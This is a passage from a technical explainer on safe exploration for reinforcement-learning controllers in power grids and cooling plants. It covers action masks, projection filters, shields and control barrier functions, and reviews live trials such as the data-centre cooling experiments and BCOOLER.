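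A single random action pushes the voltage off target once, and a stable controller then brings it back. A random change to the policy, such as noise on its parameters, can change k, as can an ordinary learning update. If kx rises above 2, even a tiny disturbance grows until equipment reaches its limits or relays trip. Limiting the size of each random action does not prevent this oscillation, because the agent's deliberate corrections cause it.

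Real grids have shown similar behaviour. Power Magazine reports that investigators traced one of the oscillations before the Iberian blackout, at 0.63 hertz, to instability involving power converters, the devices that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. Engineers also deliberately slow some equipment down. According to EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, transformers that adjust voltage ignore small errors and wait before acting to avoid operating unnecessarily. In Spain, these delays contributed to a response that was too slow.

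Random setpoints can also disturb the voltage directly. Many Spanish wind and solar plants kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. ENTSO-E found that when such plants changed output quickly, the effect on the grid was sometimes comparable to that of a switching event. If an epsilon-greedy agent set the output of such a plant, a random action could change the voltage suddenly even if no equipment was switched.

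### Test signals on a live grid

Grid operators sometimes disturb a working grid on purpose to learn how it behaves. Engineers in western North America probe the region's shared grid by slightly varying the power on a long direct-current line between the Pacific Northwest and southern California, or by briefly switching on a large resistor that absorbs power. They then measure how the rest of the grid responds, especially how quickly oscillations between distant regions die out. An oscillation of this kind, at 0.2 hertz, occurred shortly before the Iberian blackout.

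These tests are exploration in the sense that engineers act to gain information, so a rule against all exploration on critical infrastructure would forbid a useful practice. But they differ greatly from epsilon-greedy draws:

| | Probing test | Epsilon-greedy draw |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Engineers fix it in advance, so that the grid can absorb it | Any action on the list, however large its effect |
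| Duration | The signal ends on schedule, and upward and downward changes can cancel | The effect lasts until a later action reverses it |
| Timing | Operators choose suitable conditions | Any step, including during the evening peak |
| Supervision | Operators expect the disturbance and watch the response | The rule requires none |
| Stopping | Engineers end the test if the grid responds badly | The agent keeps drawing at the rate ε |

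In the first of the French competitions, an agent had to wait three steps before it could operate the same equipment again, so an unlucky line disconnection lasted at least 15 minutes. That is about 50 times as long as the whole cascade of November 2006.

A test signal can be small because engineers know when they sent it and can average many measurements. Suppose the power on a line normally fluctuates by about 100 MW, and a test adds a signal that alternates between +10 and −10 MW. A single measurement would not reveal the signal. But if the fluctuations were independent between measurements, averaging 10,000 of them would reduce the error to 100/√10,000 = 1 MW, a tenth of the signal. At ten measurements a second, this would take about 17 minutes. An agent that acts and measures once every five minutes would need about 35 days. In practice, fluctuations persist from one moment to the next,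 so both would take longer.

A small test signal shows only how the grid responds near its present state. Engineers can use it to detect oscillations that die out too slowly, but not to predict what would happen if a major line failed. They also decide what to do with the results after the test, whereas a learning agent may change its policy at the next step.

Small tests also require a control that the operator can adjust by small amounts, such as the power on a direct-current line or the voltage setpoint of a generator. A circuit breaker is either open or closed, so operators cannot test a busbar connection in small steps. To learn the effect of a switching action safely, they have to calculate it beforehand, and in November 2006 E.ON's staff left themselves too little time to do so.

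## Restricting random actions to a safe set

If engineers can predict an action's effect, they can let an agent keep choosing actions at random and stop the harmful ones before they reach the plant. An action filter between the agent and the equipment does this by removing or correcting proposed actions. Some filters need only the ratings of a pump, while others need a full model of how the plant responds.

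### Fixed ranges and rate limits

The simplest filter clips each command to a fixed range and limits how much it can change in one step. A designer might let the agent set a pump anywhere between 40% and 80% of full speed and change it by at most 5 percentage points every five minutes. These limits hold whatever the agent has learned, but they don't guarantee that the plant stays in a safe state. A tank can still overflow with the pump at 60% speed if demand stays low for long enough. In the robot-neck experiment, the tendons wore even though both kinds of limit were in place.

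A rate limit can also delay a necessary action. If someone opens a fire hydrant while the pump is at 40%, the pump needs eight steps, or about 40 minutes, to reach 80%.

Fixed ranges also cannot forbid a combination of settings while allowing each setting separately. In the earlier data-hall example, the servers tolerated warmer supply air or half the air flow, but not both. Fixed ranges can exclude the combination only by forbidding one of the two settings altogether, which also rules out some safe actions that save energy.

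Exploring within a narrow range also does not show whether a wider one would be safe. In tests by Wang and colleagues, random actions clipped to safe values did not give a neural network enough data to predict overheating.

### Masks that depend on the state

An action mask marks each action as permitted or forbidden in the current state, using rules that the designer writes. If M actions are permitted, the epsilon-greedy probabilities become

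P(best permitted action) = 1 − ε + ε/M

P(each other permitted action) = ε/M

and every forbidden action has probability zero. Suppose the tank is nearly full and the rules forbid medium and high speed. With ε = 0.1, the agent takes the better of "off" and "low" with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. For Boltzmann exploration, the program can set the value of each forbidden action to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

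In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025) train a deep Q-network in a simulated hospital department. Every minute, the network decides which waiting patients to send for a heart scan. It has 729 possible actions, but a mask limits it to those for which there are enough patients, rooms and staff. At the start of training ε is 1, so the agent picks every action at random, but the mask prevents it from assigning a room that is already in use.

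They also apply the mask when the network learns. An action the agent never takes gets no corrections, so its estimated value may be far too high. Without the mask, the maximum in the Q-learning target could select this value and spread the error to other states.

Unlike a penalty, a mask works from the first step, without any bad experience. But its guarantee is only as good as its rules. In the hospital the rules are exact, because a busy room is unavailable. A rule against high speed when the tank is 90% full relies on a prediction about the plant, and the designer may have overlooked other hazards. Even a correct rule can fail if a sensor is faulty. If the level reading sticks at 50%, the mask permits pumping into a full tank. The designer also needs to specify a fallback for when the rules forbid every action.

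### Correcting an action to the nearest safe one

When actions are continuous, there is no list to mask. The filter can instead replace an unsafe proposal a with the closest action a′ that it predicts to be safe. For a temperature limit, it solves

minimise ½ ‖a′ − a‖² subject to T(s, a′) ≤ T_max

where T(s, a′) is the temperature that a model predicts after action a′ in state s. This operation is a projection onto the safe set.

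In the data hall, the agent might propose supply air at 24°C and 50% flow, which would bring the temperature to 36°C, 4°C above the limit. If a 1°C change in supply air counts the same as a change of 10 percentage points in flow, the nearest safe action is about 22.9°C at 66% flow. A different scale would give a different correction.

Projection also changes which actions the agent explores. Suppose the flow stays at half, so the warmest safe supply air is 20°C, and the agent draws its temperature uniformly between 18°C and 30°C. On average, five in six draws are too warm, and the filter changes each of them to 20°C. Most exploration therefore happens at the limit, where even a small error in the model can cause a violation. The designer can set the limit lower, or have the agent redraw until it gets a safe action. Redrawing spreads the actions evenly over the safe range.

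Wang and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called Safari, for a simulated data centre. The agent first learned to imitate a conventional controller from historical records. This alone prevented violations for three days, but they began on the fourth, as the agent explored. Safari therefore also checks every proposal, once every 15 minutes, with a heat equation fitted to the same safe records. There are three versions:

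- Safari-1 predicts the temperature at which the hall would eventually settle.
- Safari-2 predicts how the temperature changes during the 15 minutes, and searches a grid of settings for the nearest safe one. The search takes at most 0.2 seconds.
- Safari-3 also assumes that the heat from the servers will rise as fast as it ever has in the records from its present level.

In a simulation of 50 days of learning, or 4,800 decisions, Wang and colleagues compared the first two versions with other methods. The last column gives the size that three-quarters of the violations did not exceed:

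| Method | Violations | Degrees above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for overheating | about 500 | 14.5°C |
| Full cooling after each violation | about 360 | 7.6°C |
| Projection with a linear model | about 500 | 2.3°C |
| Safari-1 | about 450 | 1.5°C |
| Safari-2 | 5 | 0.8°C |

Projection with a linear model violated the temperature limit about as often as the penalty did, but by much smaller amounts. Only the version that modelled how the temperature changed during the 15 minutes prevented nearly all violations.

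A harder test used the recorded workload of 4,000 real servers, whose heat could change between decisions. The penalty led to 3,446 violations, Safari-2 to 42 and Safari-3 to 18. The data centre used 82.2 kW with Safari-3, slightly more than the 79.5 kW with the penalty but well below the 110.7 kW under conventional control. Wang and colleagues later extended the method to halls with uneven temperatures, using a simplified airflow simulation for the predictions. This version used 14% less power than a conventional controller.

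The filter guarantees that the predicted temperature stays within the limit, but this guarantee covers the real temperature only if the model and its inputs are right. Suppose the server power meter starts reading 20% low. At half flow, the filter then predicts that the air will warm by 9.6°C instead of 12°C, so it allows supply air at 22.4°C, and the hall reaches 34.4°C. Even with good sensors, Wang and colleagues consider it difficult to rule out violations, because server heat varies unpredictably. They suggest a standby cooling unit that blows cold air into the hot zone when the temperature nears the limit.

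### Shields that look further ahead

A filter that checks only the next step can permit an action that leaves no safe action afterwards. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a quantity must stay below 1. The first action brings it to 0.25, well below the limit, but it then rises to 1.125 whatever the agent does next.

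A shield avoids such traps by working out all the possible consequences before the agent starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds.

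A program computes the shield by solving a game in which the plant is the opponent and may choose any behaviour that the model allows. The program marks every state that breaks a rule as lost, then repeatedly marks states from which the opponent can force a loss until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a lost state. For the tank, the game has 602 states and takes less than a second to solve. However, the state counts of interacting components multiply, so ten such tanks would have about 6 × 10²⁷ states.

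Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the valve has been closed for some time, and an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 currently prefers to keep it closed. One of its random draws might pass through the shield as follows:

1. The agent draws 0.04, which is below ε, so it picks between "open" and "closed" at random and gets "open".
2. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 6 litres flow in and none flow out, which would bring the level to 101 litres.
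3. The shield sends "closed" to the valve instead.
4. The agent observes the result and updates its estimates.

A filter that checked only one second ahead would have predicted at most 97 litres and opened the valve. At 93 litres, the worst case is 99 litres, so the shield would allow the same randomly chosen action. For similar reasons, it never closes the valve below 4 litres.

In another version, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses one, which amounts to a mask computed from a model. With either version, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process if it can observe the shield's state and the rule for replacing actions stays fixed. For Q-learning's convergence proof to hold, the agent must then keep trying every permitted action, but it no longer has to try the ones an operator would forbid.

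Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields with both standard exploration rules. On a grid, an epsilon-greedy Q-learning agent had to avoid walls and another robot, and only the unshielded versions received penalties. A simulated car using Boltzmann exploration never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster. The grid shields used exact models, so the grid tests do not show how well a shield works when its model is inaccurate.

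If the real plant always stays within the model's bounds, the shield guarantees that the agent never breaks a rule and always has at least one permitted action. The shield needs only these bounds, not the probability of each behaviour. The guarantee ends if the readings contradict the model, perhaps because the inlet delivers 3 litres per second. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues counts this as a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action from then on. A sensor error can cause an accident even when the readings fit the model. For example, if the level reads 5 litres low, the shield may open the valve when the true level is 98 litres.

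Rules can also conflict in situations that the designer assumed would never occur. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because it might cause an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Their method detects such events, pauses the agent and computes a new shield from weaker assumptions and, if necessary, weaker rules. In the mine, it would have to relax either the rule against flooding or the rule against explosions, and engineers should probably make that choice in advance.

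### Control barrier functions

Where engineers can describe a plant by equations of motion, a control barrier function can keep it within limits without a finite list of states. The designer picks a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u under the control u, the condition is

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

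The left side is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant. The margin h can therefore shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so a system that starts inside the safe set never leaves it. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes the standard filter, which applies the control closest to the agent's proposal among those that satisfy this inequality.

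For a tank with an adjustable valve, h can be the free space in litres. With α = 0.1 per second, the net inflow per second may be at most a tenth of the free space. The filter allows a randomly chosen net inflow of 2 litres per second while at least 20 litres are free. With 5 litres free, it cuts that inflow to 0.5 litres per second.

This guarantee requires continuous correction. If each command lasts Δ seconds, the tank can gain up to αhΔ litres before the next correction, so αΔ must not exceed 1. An agent that acts every five minutes would need an α no greater than 1/300 per second. With 50 litres free, it could then add at most about 0.17 litres per second, so it could explore only a narrow range of inflow rates.

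The inequality may also have no solution. In the earlier reactor example, full cooling could no longer stop the temperature from rising once it passed 96°C. The designer therefore has to place the edge of the safe set below 96°C, not at the permitted maximum of 110°C.

In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how to check for this in advance when the plant and its limits are linear. In the simplest case, all the limits act on one control and reduce to a lower and an upper bound on it. A permitted action exists if the range between these bounds overlaps with the range the equipment can produce. Their method finds the states where the two ranges overlap. In those states, the filter only has to clip the command to a range that depends on the state. A larger α can remove some conflicts, but others remain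 at any value.

In some plants the control does not act directly on the limited quantity. A valve may change the temperature of a cooling jacket first and that of the reactor only later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the basic inequality cannot then be enforced, because the control has no immediate effect on h. Higher-order versions of the inequality also limit how fast the plant approaches the edge of the safe set. A filter can keep the plant safe but stop it from doing its job, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies filtered systems that settle in the wrong state or cycle.

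### Growing a safe set from a known safe action

Lu and colleagues start with much less knowledge. They know only one action that is safe if the agent keeps repeating it. In a data centre, this might be running the fans and cooling water at very high settings, which is expensive but keeps the air cool. The agent first tries actions close to this one, then moves further away as it learns how the system responds.

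Their method assumes that the plant is linear and stable, with normally distributed noise:

x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

The method uses past data to estimate the matrices A and B and a bound on the error in them. It then looks for the largest distance δ from the safe action within which any sequence of actions keeps the plant within its limits, for every model within the error bound. The agent may draw its actions at random inside that region. More data reduce the error bound and so enlarge the region.

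In simulations based on part of a cooling system at Google, the agent set a fan speed and a water flow every 30 seconds. The region of safe actions was large when the model was exact but shrank quickly as the model's error grew. Once the error exceeded 2.15%, the region contained only the original safe action.

An agent restricted to one action cannot learn what the others do, so its model never improves enough to lift the restriction. The method therefore needs earlier data in which the settings varied enough to show their effects, a condition called persistent excitation.

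The region also grows slowly, because halving the error takes about four times as much data. After 20,000 steps, or about a week on one cooling unit, the error bound was 1.5%. The true error was only 0.4%, so the method ruled out many actions that were safe. Exploring around several safe actions at once, instead of only the original one, reduced the bound to 1.1%.

The guarantee is statistical, and the risk adds up over time. If each ten-minute run has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a limit, continuous exploration would break a limit about once a week. The experiments tested a weaker requirement, that only the average state stay within limits. The search for the worst possible model is also approximate, so it may miss a model under which some actions in the region are unsafe.

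SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, also expands a safe set but does not assume a linear plant. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the effect of each untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. SafeOpt then adds settings that are very likely to be safe. It assumes that nearby settings have similar effects, which would not hold if the plant had a sudden threshold.

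### Can the filter come off after training?

An agent that trains behind a filter, or shield, may never learn to act safely by itself. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the agent when the shield replaces an unsafe action. The first gives the proposed action the reward that the safe replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, which may even become part of its best policy. The second penalizes the proposed action, which discourages the agent from proposing it again but does not guarantee that it will stop. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

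Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, propose to remove the filter gradually instead. Their agent controls batteries on a simulated electricity grid under attack, where they consider projection too slow for an emergency. They also argue that constant correction creates "projection dependence", because the network never has to learn the limits. During training, the agent therefore applies a mixture of its proposal a and the nearest safe action a′:

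β a + (1 − β) a′

Here β is a mixing weight, not an inverse temperature. It rises from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps, while penalties train the network to stay within the limits. After that, the agent acts without a filter.

Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues say that this ensures safety throughout training, but their definition contradicts the claim. If a is unsafe, no safe action is closer to it than a′. For any β above zero, the mixture is closer to a than a′ is, so it must be unsafe. In the data hall at half flow, suppose the agent proposes supply air at 24°C and the filter corrects it to 20°C. The mixture is 20.4°C when β is 0.1 and 22°C when β is 0.5, which brings the hall to 32.4°C and 34°C. As β rises, the plant's safety depends more on what the network has learned.

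The agent adds random noise to its preferred action throughout training, and once β reaches 1, this noise also reaches the equipment unfiltered. The mathematical results bound violations for the policy that training converges to, not for the noisy actions taken during training. The Pong experiments by Saunders and colleagues showed that a network that is still learning can return to actions it had learned to avoid.

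If the filter stays on, engineers can safely measure what the agent has learned by counting how often it proposes an unsafe action. However, showing that such proposals are very rare takes as many trials as showing that harm is rare, and the policy must not change during those trials. There is also little to gain from removing the filter on a slow plant. For example, Safari-2 needs at most 0.2 seconds to correct an action that then stays in force for 15 minutes.

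## Live trials of random exploration in cooling plants

Engineers from Google and DeepMind have let learning controllers act at random in working buildings. In one trial, they randomly varied the fans and water valves on a data-centre floor for three hours to learn how the cooling system responded. In another, a controller ran the cooling plants of two large sites on alternate days for three months and made one decision in 20 at random. The researchers reported no damage in either trial, and cooling cost less than under the existing controllers.

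### Three hours of random fan speeds and valve positions

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the data-centre trial. The server floor had many dozens of cooling units, each with a fan that blew hot air past cold-water pipes and a valve that controlled the water flow. The units had to keep the air in front of the servers near a target temperature and keep the air pressure slightly lower behind the servers than in front, so that cool air flowed through.

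Each unit had its own simple feedback controller, which engineers had tuned by hand. Setting up such controllers on a new floor typically takes weeks. The researchers wanted a controller to learn one model of the whole floor in a few hours. Their model is linear and uses the last five 30-second steps to predict the next one. It began with no information about the floor and predicted that nothing would change.

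To collect data, the controller changed every fan speed and valve opening u at each 30-second step by the rule

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v))

where v is a new random number drawn uniformly between −Δ and Δ. Each control therefore follows a random walk that stops at the edges of a fixed range. The researchers based the range on historical data, and they limited the step size Δ because large changes can wear out the hardware. Where no records exist, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually.

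The paper does not give the values of u_min, u_max or Δ, so suppose a fan may run between 40% and 80% of full speed, and Δ is 5 percentage points. The fan then changes by about 2.5 points per step on average. If the controller drew a new speed from the whole range each time, the average change would be about 13 points. Over three hours, or 360 steps, a random walk without limits would typically drift about 55 points, so the fan still covers its whole range without sudden jumps.

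These limits apply to the fans and valves, not to the resulting temperatures. In the published NIPS reviews of *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), one reviewer asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points while exploring. The paper describes no such check and gives no count of temperature violations during the three hours. The evidence that exploration was safe is the researchers' own statement and a plot of one run.

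Three hours was enough partly because the floor had a regular layout. Units with similar surroundings shared the same model parameters, so one unit's random moves also provided information about the others. With 50 units, for instance, 360 steps would provide up to 18,000 data points. A controller that adjusts a single pump every five minutes would need about two months to collect as many.

### Why a week of routine data taught less

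Lazic and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three sets of data:

- Model 1 used the three hours of random exploration.
- Model 2 used a week of records from the ordinary controllers, which is 56 times as much data.
- Model 3 used three hours in which the controller always took the action that its current model rated best, with no exploratory actions.

Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. The researchers compared average costs using only the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets. Cost here is a weighted measure of fan power and water use, not an amount of money:

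| Temperature of water entering the units | Server load | Model 1: random exploration | Model 2: routine records | Model 3: no exploratory actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | All | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

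Model 1 had the lowest cost in all four conditions. The water was warmer during Model 3's test, but this explains little of the cost gap between the two models. Under the same mix of conditions as Model 1, Model 3's average cost would have been about 137 instead of 140.4.

The advantage over Model 2 is less certain. Without the restriction to times and places near the targets, the average costs were 115.9 for Model 1 and 116.6 for Model 2. The two controllers used about the same amount of power and water overall, but the Model 2 controller missed its targets more often. Each result comes from a single test of about a day.

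Even so, it is striking that a week of records was no better than three hours of exploration. The records lacked persistent excitation, because the settings in them did not vary enough to show their effects. Suppose x is the number of degrees by which the air exceeds its target, and u is the number of percentage points by which the valve is open beyond its normal position. Let the true response be

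x′ = 0.9x − 0.02u

and suppose the ordinary controller always opens the valve by 10 points for each degree, so that u = 10x. Every record then shows x′ = 0.7x. At least three models fit these records perfectly:

| Model | Prediction when x = 1 and u = 10 | Prediction when x = 1 and u = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = 0.9x − 0.02u (true) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| x′ = 0.7x (valve has no effect) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| x′ = 1.1x − 0.04u (valve has twice its true effect) | 0.7 | 0.3 |

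Moving the valve randomly can show which model is right, but a year of such records could not, because the controller never chooses u = 20 when x = 1.

Persistent excitation is formally defined using weighted combinations of the measured quantities and inputs, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The data are persistently exciting if there is a window length N and a positive number c such that, for every such combination, its squared values add up to at least c over every N consecutive steps. In the example, u − 10x is always zero, so the records fail the condition however long they are.

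The data centre's ordinary controllers created a similar problem by keeping the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. Lazic and colleagues suggest that Model 2 may have learned this relationship instead of the effect of the fans and valves. Temperatures also changed so little that a model could be nearly right by predicting no change.

The data for Model 3 covered a wider range of settings than the routine records, but its controller treated each estimate as exact. Such a controller can settle on a wrong model, just as a greedy agent can settle on a worse action, because neither takes the actions that would reveal its error.

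The random moves stopped after the three hours. From then on, the controller searched at each step for the sequence of settings with the lowest predicted cost and applied only the first setting. It kept updating the model, but only with observations that differed from the prediction by more than twice the typical error, so that routine data would not outweigh the exploratory data. Lazic and colleagues note that a controller in long-term use may need to explore again as conditions change.

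Model 1's controller reduced the cost of cooling by 6% when it had the same temperature targets as the ordinary controllers, and by about 9% when it directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers. However, the ordinary controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. The researchers say they would need longer experiments to measure the savings precisely.

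### A controller that combines both rules

In August 2018, Google announced that another system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of actions will affect energy use. The system rejects actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action again, and operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time.

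Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gasparik and colleagues attribute the improvement to more data, but the weather may also have helped, since one operator praised the system for learning to use winter conditions. They do not say whether the system ever acted at random.

A later system with a similar algorithm did. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. They call it BCOOLER. Both plants use chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water for the rest of the building. BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of pumps in use. Every five minutes, it does the following:

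1. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a complete set of 12 settings. All of them satisfy 59 action constraints, which limit the settings themselves, and most are close to the previous action.
2. Ten neural networks predict what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the average power use, E, and the highest or lowest value of each of 24 measured quantities that have limits. For every prediction, BCOOLER calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ across the ten networks.
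3. It discards every candidate for which μ + ασ exceeds the limit on any of the 24 quantities. (For a lower limit, the test is reversed.)
4. It draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. If the number is at least ε, it exploits by taking the candidate with the highest value of −μ_E − ασ_E.
5. If the number is below ε, it explores by drawing a candidate with probability proportional to exp(β(−μ_E + ασ_E)).
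6. It sends the action to the building's control system, which runs its own safety checks and can modify the action.

The trials used ε = 0.05, α = 1 and β = 0.01. BCOOLER chooses between steps 4 and 5 using epsilon-greedy, and draws an action in step 5 using the Boltzmann rule. Unlike the plain form of either rule, it also accounts for uncertainty. The standard deviation is large where the ten networks disagree, which tends to happen for actions with little data. BCOOLER counts this uncertainty against a candidate action in steps 3 and 4, but in its favour in step 5.

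Suppose that only four candidates remain to be checked and that the water temperature must stay at or below 7°C:

| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°C) | Exploitation score | Probability in an exploratory draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | −305 | 28.5% |
| B | 295 ± 20 | 6.2 ± 0.3 | −315 | 34.8% |
| C | 310 ± 40 | 6.1 ± 0.5 | −350 | 36.6% |
| D | 280 ± 5 | 6.8 ± 0.4 | discarded | 0 |

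Candidate D would use the least power, but BCOOLER discards it because its temperature could reach 7.2°C. When BCOOLER exploits, it chooses A, because B's predicted power use is only slightly lower and much less certain. When it explores, it is most likely to choose C, which has the highest predicted power use but also the most uncertain prediction.

The probabilities for A, B and C are similar because β is only 0.01. Luo and colleagues call β a temperature, but it multiplies the score, so it is an inverse temperature, equivalent here to a τ of 100. They do not give the units of the score. If it is in kilowatts, as in the table, a candidate whose score is 100 kW worse is 2.7 times less likely to be drawn. If it is in the normalised units that the networks use in training, exploratory draws are almost uniform, and most of the protection comes from the filter and from generating candidates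 close to the previous action.

The filter's margin is fairly small. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a candidate that barely passed the test for one limit would break that limit about 16% of the time.

BCOOLER could not explore every action. Starting or stopping a chiller affects the plant for a long time, and the engineers did not want a chiller to switch on or off more than once every two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so a fixed rule decided how many chillers to run. The order in which the chillers took turns had effects lasting weeks, and the researchers left it out of the trial.

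### Savings and violations at the two sites

BCOOLER and the existing controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing controllers before the trials, which made the comparison fairly demanding.

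The researchers had to guarantee that BCOOLER met the 59 action constraints, but they accepted small violations of the 24 limits on measured quantities. At one site, BCOOLER stayed within these limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the researchers then adjusted those limits with Trane, which supplied the building controls. These changes make the record harder to interpret, because some limits during the trial did not reflect what the plant needed.

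Facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote down conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. The plant automatically returned to its ordinary controller when this happened, or when BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. In every case, an operator had to turn a switch before BCOOLER could resume control.

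The trials do not show how much of the saving came from exploration. Measuring that would have required an ablation, which means running a second version without random draws under comparable weather and loads, and Luo and colleagues had no time for this. Savings grew during the trial, but more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather might have caused the increase.

There is indirect evidence that varied data helped. The existing controllers followed fixed rules, and many of their settings never changed. Networks trained on their records often predicted energy use from the other measurements without using the actions. For example, the networks failed to learn how the number of pumps running on one water circuit affected energy use. The researchers addressed this by training only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the existing controllers.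 They give the same explanation that Lazic and colleagues give for Model 2. But 95% of BCOOLER's decisions were not random, so much of the useful variety may have come from those decisions.

The trials were also too short to show that serious harm is very rare. About 14 of BCOOLER's 288 daily decisions were exploratory, which comes to about 650 exploratory decisions per site over the whole trial. If none of them caused serious harm, the designer could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 200 exploratory decisions would.

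### Why cooling plants can tolerate random actions

Both trials benefited from conditions that many other plants lack. Temperatures in a building change slowly. If a random setting warms the air by 0.1°C per minute, the air is only half a degree warmer when BCOOLER makes its next decision five minutes later and can correct the setting. The European grid failure of 2006 left no time for such a correction.

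In a cooling plant, exceeding a limit slightly often does little harm. At one site, BCOOLER learned that a chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F (1.1°C) too high, so it set the chiller's target 2°F above the limit to get water exactly at the limit. If a technician then recalibrated the sensor, the water would be 2°F too warm until BCOOLER adapted. A building can usually tolerate that, but a reactor close to runaway or a pipe near its pressure rating might not tolerate a similarly small error.

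The ordinary controller was also always available and could still cool the building after a bad action. Switching back to an ordinary controller would not repair a burst pipe or reconnect a power grid that had already split.

The data-centre floor also had the advantage of many cooling units working side by side. Their random changes were independent, so they partly cancelled, which cannot happen in a town that depends on a single pump. If ten units affect the air at one sensor equally, their random changes together typically have about three times the effect of one unit's change, rather than ten times.

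On the server floor, random actions were also easy to undo because the fans and valves moved in small steps, each of which the controller could reverse 30 seconds later. At the two chiller plants, the researchers did not randomize the number of chillers to run, which was the decision with the most lasting effects. The trials therefore support random exploration through small, reversible changes within a familiar range, but they provide no evidence about abrupt or irreversible actions.

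### Recent trials

Few learning controllers have been used in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had used a controller in a real one. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind progress in the algorithms.

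The largest recent trial avoided random exploration. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on historical records and ran it for more than 2,000 hours in a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator first let it control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them. It improved the energy efficiency of the cooling units by 14% to 21% without breaking any temperature limit. The researchers also compared it with other methods on a test system with 22 servers, which they had built because any violation would be unacceptable in a working data centre. On the test system, two competing learning methods used little energy but overheated the air.

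Meta (2026) also trained its controller in a simulator to keep trial and error away from its live equipment. In a pilot at one data centre, the controller cut supply fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Meta has since extended the approach to its other air-cooled data centres.

The data-centre company Equinix lets its controller experiment on working equipment. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, describes a model that makes small changes to the temperature and humidity of the air, observes the results, and repeats the kinds of change that save energy. A separate program blocks any recommendation that would take the site outside its safe range, and sends the model a signal so that it avoids similar ones. Equinix reports saving 900 megawatt-hours a year at a site in Frankfurt. Benitez does not explain how the model chooses its changes or how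 often the program blocks them, so the article gives little evidence about the risk of these experiments.

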